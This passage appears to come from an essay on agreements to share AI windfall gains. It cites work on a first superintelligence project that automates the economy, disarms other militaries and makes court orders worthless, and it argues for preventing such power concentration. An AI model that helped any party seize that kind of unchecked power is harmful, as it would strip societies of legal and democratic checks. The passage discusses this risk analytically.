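All the earlier winners were less powerful than the societies they operated in. Kellogg had to obey Idaho's courts, and even Jersey Standard feared the Department of Justice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a winner that might not have to obey anyone. The first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military and stop anybody else from catching up. Forethought calls this speculative but plausible. If it happened, court orders and share certificates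 would be worthless. Evidence about mines and baseball players would then do harm if it persuaded people that they were safe.

A less extreme future could also break old agreements. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that existing agreements may weaken when institutions have to cope with very fast change. If AI causes a catastrophe, there may be no gains left to share.

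Taxes, regulation and treaties would also fail against an all-powerful winner, so this is a reason to prevent anyone from gaining that much power rather than a specific objection to sharing agreements. The precedents remain useful in the many less extreme futures where a winner would be enormously rich but would still need electricity, chips, customers and a government's permission to operate.

The gain could also be so large that sharing it widely would take little generosity. Bostrom imagines a slightly generous person who ends up owning 1,000 galaxies and, by giving away 0.1 per cent of that wealth, could provide everyone alive today with ten solar systems. But he doubts that such a remote prospect would reassure a government that fears losing the race, and thinks that shares the government already owns might reassure it more.
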